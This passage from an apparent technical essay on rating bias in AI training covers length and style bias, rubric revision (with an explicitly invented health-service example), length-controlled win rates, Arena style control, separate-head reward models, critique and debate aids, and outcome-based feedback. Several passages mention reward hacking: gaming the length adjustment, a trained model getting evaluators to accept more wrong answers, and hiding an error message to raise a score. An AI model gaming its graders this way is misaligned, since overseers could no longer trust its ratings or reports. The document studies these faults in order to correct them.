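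These calculations treat every rating as independent. If each rater judges 30 pairs, and verdicts from the same rater have a correlation of 0.02, the required number of pairs rises by a factor of $1 + 29 \times 0.02 = 1.58$. The developer would then need about 2,420 pairs for each rubric in the design with separate sets.

It is also hard to lengthen an answer without changing what it claims. For 31 of the 46 edits in Chen and colleagues' first batch of lengthened sentences, most annotators thought the edit had changed how much the sentence claimed. Phrases such as "as is well known" look like padding but assert something. After the researchers added an automatic check for such phrases, the number fell to 5 of 46.

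### A worked decision

The figures in this example are invented. A health service rewrites its instructions for comparing medical answers, telling raters to ignore length and choose the answer that covers more items on a list of topics. New raters apply the old and new versions to the same answers. For the validity test, the service uses 400 pairs that a pharmacist has already judged. She preferred the longer answer in half of them.

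| Measure | Old | New | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer of two equally good answers wins (1,000 pairs) | 60% | 50% | −13 to −7 |
| Two raters choose the same answer | 66% | 79% | not calculated |
| Rater chooses the pharmacist's preferred answer (400 pairs) | 64% | 65% | −4 to +6 |
| Rater notices a planted false statement (200 answers) | 31% | 30% | −7 to +5 |

The revision passes the reliance test because raters no longer favour the longer of two equally good answers. Raters also agree with each other more, probably because checking a list of topics is easier than judging overall quality. But the revision fails the validity test, since raters choose the better answer about as often as before and still miss about 70% of the planted errors. The interval includes a gain of a few points, so a larger test might find a small improvement, but the result for planted errors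 gives little reason to expect one.

The validity result combines two opposite changes. When the longer answer was better, raters chose correctly 76% of the time under the old instructions and 66% under the new ones. When the shorter answer was better, their accuracy rose from 52% to 64%. Relying on length had helped raters in the first kind of pair but misled them in the second. If the longer answer is better in 70% of the pairs the service normally sees, the new instructions would lower overall accuracy from about 69% to 65%.

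The service should therefore not treat the problem as fixed or train a system on the new ratings yet. It could still try best-of-16 selection with both versions of the instructions and have the pharmacist check the winners. If the winners under the new instructions are shorter but contain as many false statements, the revision will have made the advice quicker to read but no safer.

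## Corrections that do not depend on the rubric

In the worked decision, new instructions stopped raters from favouring length, but the raters still missed about 70% of the planted errors. Other raters may keep favouring length regardless of the instructions. In such cases, the developer can adjust the scores without changing the rubric, change the reward model trained on them, help raters check the answers, or collect ratings once the consequences are known.

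### Adjusting scores for length and style

A statistical adjustment estimates how often an answer would win if its style matched its rival's. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduces one for AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. Rezaei and colleagues reported length-adjusted win rates on this test, as did the attack-and-repair study.

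The unadjusted test was easy to manipulate. The reference model, a version of GPT-4, scores 50% against itself by definition. When the researchers told it to answer in as much detail as possible, its win rate rose to 64.3%, and when they told it to be concise, it fell to 22.9%. They then fitted this regression to the judge's choices:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \text{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

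The logistic function turns any number into a probability. The first two terms, $\theta_m$ and $\theta_b$, are the general strengths of the model and the reference model. Their answers have lengths $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$, $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference in length, and $\phi$ is the credit the judge gives for length. The tanh function levels off, so the first hundred extra words count for more than the tenth hundred. The last term accounts for instructions that are harder for one model than for the other.

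Dubois and colleagues calculated the adjusted win rate by setting the length term to zero and averaging the predicted probabilities over the test's 805 instructions. GPT-4's win rate then ranged only from 41.9% when concise to 51.6% when detailed. The adjustment also raised the ranking's correlation with votes on Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena) from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. Those voters may overvalue length too, so the improvement mainly suggests that the AI judge overvalued it more than they did.

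The adjustment can also remove credit that a longer answer deserves. Suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons and the regression attributes its whole lead to length, so the adjusted win rate is 50%. If half of the length term reflects useful facts in the longer answers, a fair figure would be about 55%. Like the regressions on ratings, this one can't separate the effect of length itself from the effect of those facts.

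The length adjustment also needs each model to have written some long answers and some short ones. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check this, so the adjusted figure for a model that always writes at length may be inaccurate. A developer could also exploit the adjustment. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the reference answers and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the adjusted rate was 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to the answers' short length. Limiting the size of the length term reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%, which is still far too high.

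Chatbot Arena applies the same idea to human votes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add style to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \text{logistic}\left(\beta_i - \beta_j + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\right)$$

Here $\beta_i$ and $\beta_j$ are the strengths of the two models, and each $z_k$ measures how much their answers differ in one feature: length, headings, bold type or lists. The length measure is based on the difference divided by the combined length, so 40 words against 20 counts for much more than 520 against 500. The weights $\gamma_k$ show how much voters reward each feature, and length had by far the largest weight. When LMSYS (2024), the group behind the site, introduced the method in August, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1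 405B rose. Li and colleagues acknowledge that length and real quality may be correlated in ways their analysis doesn't capture, and propose randomised trials to separate their effects.

The method is still in use, though the 2024 rankings are out of date. Chatbot Arena is now called Arena, and LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a third-party tracker, lists the style-controlled scores as its default view for text. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emojis and emotional tone to the style features, and the ranking in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) also controls for how long an answer takes to load.

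Arena doesn't apply the same correction everywhere. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), its ranking of search systems has defaulted to unadjusted scores since August 2025, because style affects votes differently there. In May 2026, it added corrections for two biases in a new source of votes, one towards the answer on the left and the other towards models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. A developer should likewise estimate style weights separately for each type of task, and publish the raw scores alongside the adjusted ones.

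### Changing the reward model

Adjusting a ranking doesn't change the answers. If the developer trains on ratings, the correction has to reach the reward model.

One method gives the reward model two outputs, or heads, one for quality and one for length. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, train the sum of the two scores to predict which answer people preferred. At the same time, they minimise

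$$|\rho(r_Q, L)| - \rho(r_L, L)$$

where $r_Q$ and $r_L$ are the quality and length scores, $L$ is the length of the answer, and $\rho$ is the correlation. This pushes the correlation between quality score and length towards zero, while the length score absorbs whatever length can predict. The researchers then discard the length score and train the system on the quality score alone. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues used a similar separation for bold type and lists.

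| Measure | Ordinary reward model | Quality score only |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with length | 0.422 | 0.008 |
| Accuracy in predicting people's choices | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy when people chose the longer answer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy when people chose the shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

The correlation with length almost disappeared with little loss of accuracy, but the last two rows are less encouraging. People chose the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. Together with the two accuracies, that figure implies that the ordinary reward model scored the longer answer higher in about 78% of pairs, and that the quality score was higher for the longer answer in about 73%, both more often than people chose it. The likely reason is that the researchers calculated the correlation across answers to different questions, while training depends on comparing answers to the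 same question. Anyone who uses this method should check how often the longer of two answers to the same question scores higher.

GPT-4 preferred answers from the systems trained on the quality score to answers of similar length from ordinarily trained systems. So did eight students, who compared answers to 60 prompts at each of three lengths. The difference was small on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Among systems that wrote about 230 tokens, those trained on the quality score got 34.6% and the ordinarily trained ones got 33.9%. Removing the reward for length can let accuracy influence the score more, but it doesn't teach the reward model to recognise false claims.

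Another method adds training pairs that contradict the bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. The study first used an AI model to exaggerate one feature at a time in existing answers, then compared reward models' choices with the majority verdict of three people. The exaggerated features correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12 on average) but positively with those of a strong reward model (0.36 on average). Much of this bias therefore entered after the rating, so changing the raters' instructions could not remove it directly.

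To correct it, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and rewrote the rejected answer to include it. They then trained the reward model on these pairs, in which the padded or flattering answer lost. On average, the model's disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the gap between the model's and people's rates of preferring the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

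Results for individual features varied widely around the average. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user. Before the correction, the reward models had favored lists about as much as people did and agreement somewhat less, so training against these features overcorrected. A developer should measure each bias first and correct only those that exceed what the target justifies.

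The rewritten answers had also lost their original comparisons, so a reward model could often get the new pairs right without learning anything about the added feature. Pairing an answer with a padded version of itself would isolate the feature better. The experiment also scores reward models against human judgments, so if people had liked flattery too much, a reward model that agreed with them would have scored well.

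### Helping raters see the target

None of these corrections would help the ibuprofen rater notice the false sentence about meals. She needs more time, better sources or someone to point it out.

Giving raters more time is inefficient on its own. Suppose the long answer makes 15 claims, one of them false. A rater who checks three claims at random has a 20% chance of finding the false one, and she would have to check 12 to have an 80% chance. At the price Niwa and colleagues paid per claim, checking three costs $22.50 and checking 12 costs $90. Any help that directs her to the doubtful claims is therefore valuable, provided it is accurate.

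Search tools let a rater check a claim against a source. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 crowdworkers judged factual claims with the help of retrieved passages or an AI model's explanation. Those who read the explanations were faster than those who read the passages and about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Explanations that argued both for and against a claim reduced this problem, but didn't significantly outperform the retrieved passages. A rater who has a reliable reference sheet may gain little from an AI explanation except speed.

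In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues had an AI model write critiques listing possible faults in summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked without them. Critiques suit hurried raters because checking a specific possible fault takes less time than searching the whole answer.

Some of the criticisms an AI critic makes are false. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, found that AI critics invented some of the bugs they reported in computer programs, which could lead a reviewer into mistakes she would otherwise have avoided. People working with the critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones. So a rater should have to confirm each criticism before deducting points for it. Critiques can also introduce a new proxy.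 A longer answer gives the critic more to criticise, so raters who count criticisms will start to favour short answers.

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. The hope is that each side will expose the other's errors. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested this with questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. People chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor the arguments. Much of that gain may come from the information in the debate, including quotations from the story, rather than the contest between the debaters.

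*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) tests the effect of opposing arguments more directly, by comparing debate with advice from a single AI model. People judging claims about COVID-19 were about 10% more accurate after a debate than after the one-sided advice. The benefit was smaller for people who started out sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19. If the same holds for grading, debate will least help the raters whose initial impressions are furthest from the truth.

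Debate has also failed to help. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave people written arguments for two competing answers and a round of counter-arguments. These readers did no better than people who saw no arguments. Wen, Zhong and colleagues' evaluators, who heard only one side and had three minutes, accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained. Before relying on any of these aids, the developer should test it on answers with known errors, including cases where the aid is wrong, because average accuracy can rise while raters become worse at those cases.

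### Waiting for the consequences

A rater who judges an answer as soon as it arrives has to predict whether it will help. In Lang and colleagues' installation example, a rater who tries to open the program first gives a hidden failure a score of 0 instead of 0.6, so hiding the error message no longer raises the score.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose a way to do this without waiting for real outcomes. An AI model simulates what would happen after the user followed the advice, and the evaluator sees the simulated outcome before giving feedback. In tests on shopping, restaurant and course advice, systems trained this way served users' goals better than systems trained on immediate feedback. But the simulation has to get the relevant consequence right. If it wrongly treats ibuprofen taken with a meal as harmless to blood pressure, the evaluator won't see the harm.

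Feedback based on real outcomes avoids that problem, but it can still reward a bad answer if the harm is rare. If the false sentence harmed one patient in 1,000, the other 999 might honestly report from experience that the advice worked well.

Engagement, such as votes, can stand in for outcomes. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared engagement with AI models' predictions of what people like, using 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. Because some questions are seen by more people than others, they ranked answers by votes only against other answers to the same question, then sorted them into four levels. They asked AI models to write an answer for each level, and scored a sample of the original and AI-written answers for explicit reasoning, emotional appeal and memorable expression.

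As the target level rose, the AI models added more claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation. Among real answers, explicit reasoning had a weak negative association with votes, while emotion and expression had stronger positive ones. A predictor trained on the AI-written answers ranked other AI-written answers by level with a correlation of 0.947, but its correlation on real answers was −0.073. AI judges did little better at ranking the real answers, with correlations from −0.127 to 0.182.

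So an AI grader's idea of a popular answer can be far from what people vote for. But votes are a proxy too. A vivid story about taking ibuprofen with dinner might get more votes than a dull warning about kidneys, and a developer who trained on votes would then get more vivid stories. Zhang and colleagues treat votes as signals, not direct measurements of preference, and their results are associations, so they can't show that adding emotion would win votes. The human measures also conflicted. In a separate test, people chose an ordinary AI-written answer over a matched real one 60.4% of the time, even though they usually recognised the real one as more human.

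Measures of behaviour need the same scrutiny. In June 2026, Arena began ranking AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, partly by whether users downloaded the resulting files, retried or expressed disapproval. One measure counted how often a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. Arena changed the calculation in September because models that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and a model that was right the first time earned none. Users may also download a file that is wrong and might not discover the error until weeks later.

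### Matching the remedy to the fault

The table gives the first thing to try for each of the three faults described at the start, and the damage it could do.

| Fault | Evidence for it | First remedy | Check for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdirected rating | Padding or formatting raises scores even though the instructions exclude them | To compare systems, adjust the scores; to train one, use separate scores or edited pairs in the reward model | Do long answers that a specialist considers better now lose? |
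| Rubric omission | A careful grader gives full marks to an answer that a specialist rejects | Add the missing criterion, using specialist checks and later outcomes to find it | Does the new criterion reward something that is easy to fake? |
| Misapplied criterion | The rubric covers accuracy, but planted errors still pass | Give raters sources and critiques they must verify; replace a weak AI grader with a stronger one | Do graders now reject true claims, or accept whatever the critique says? |
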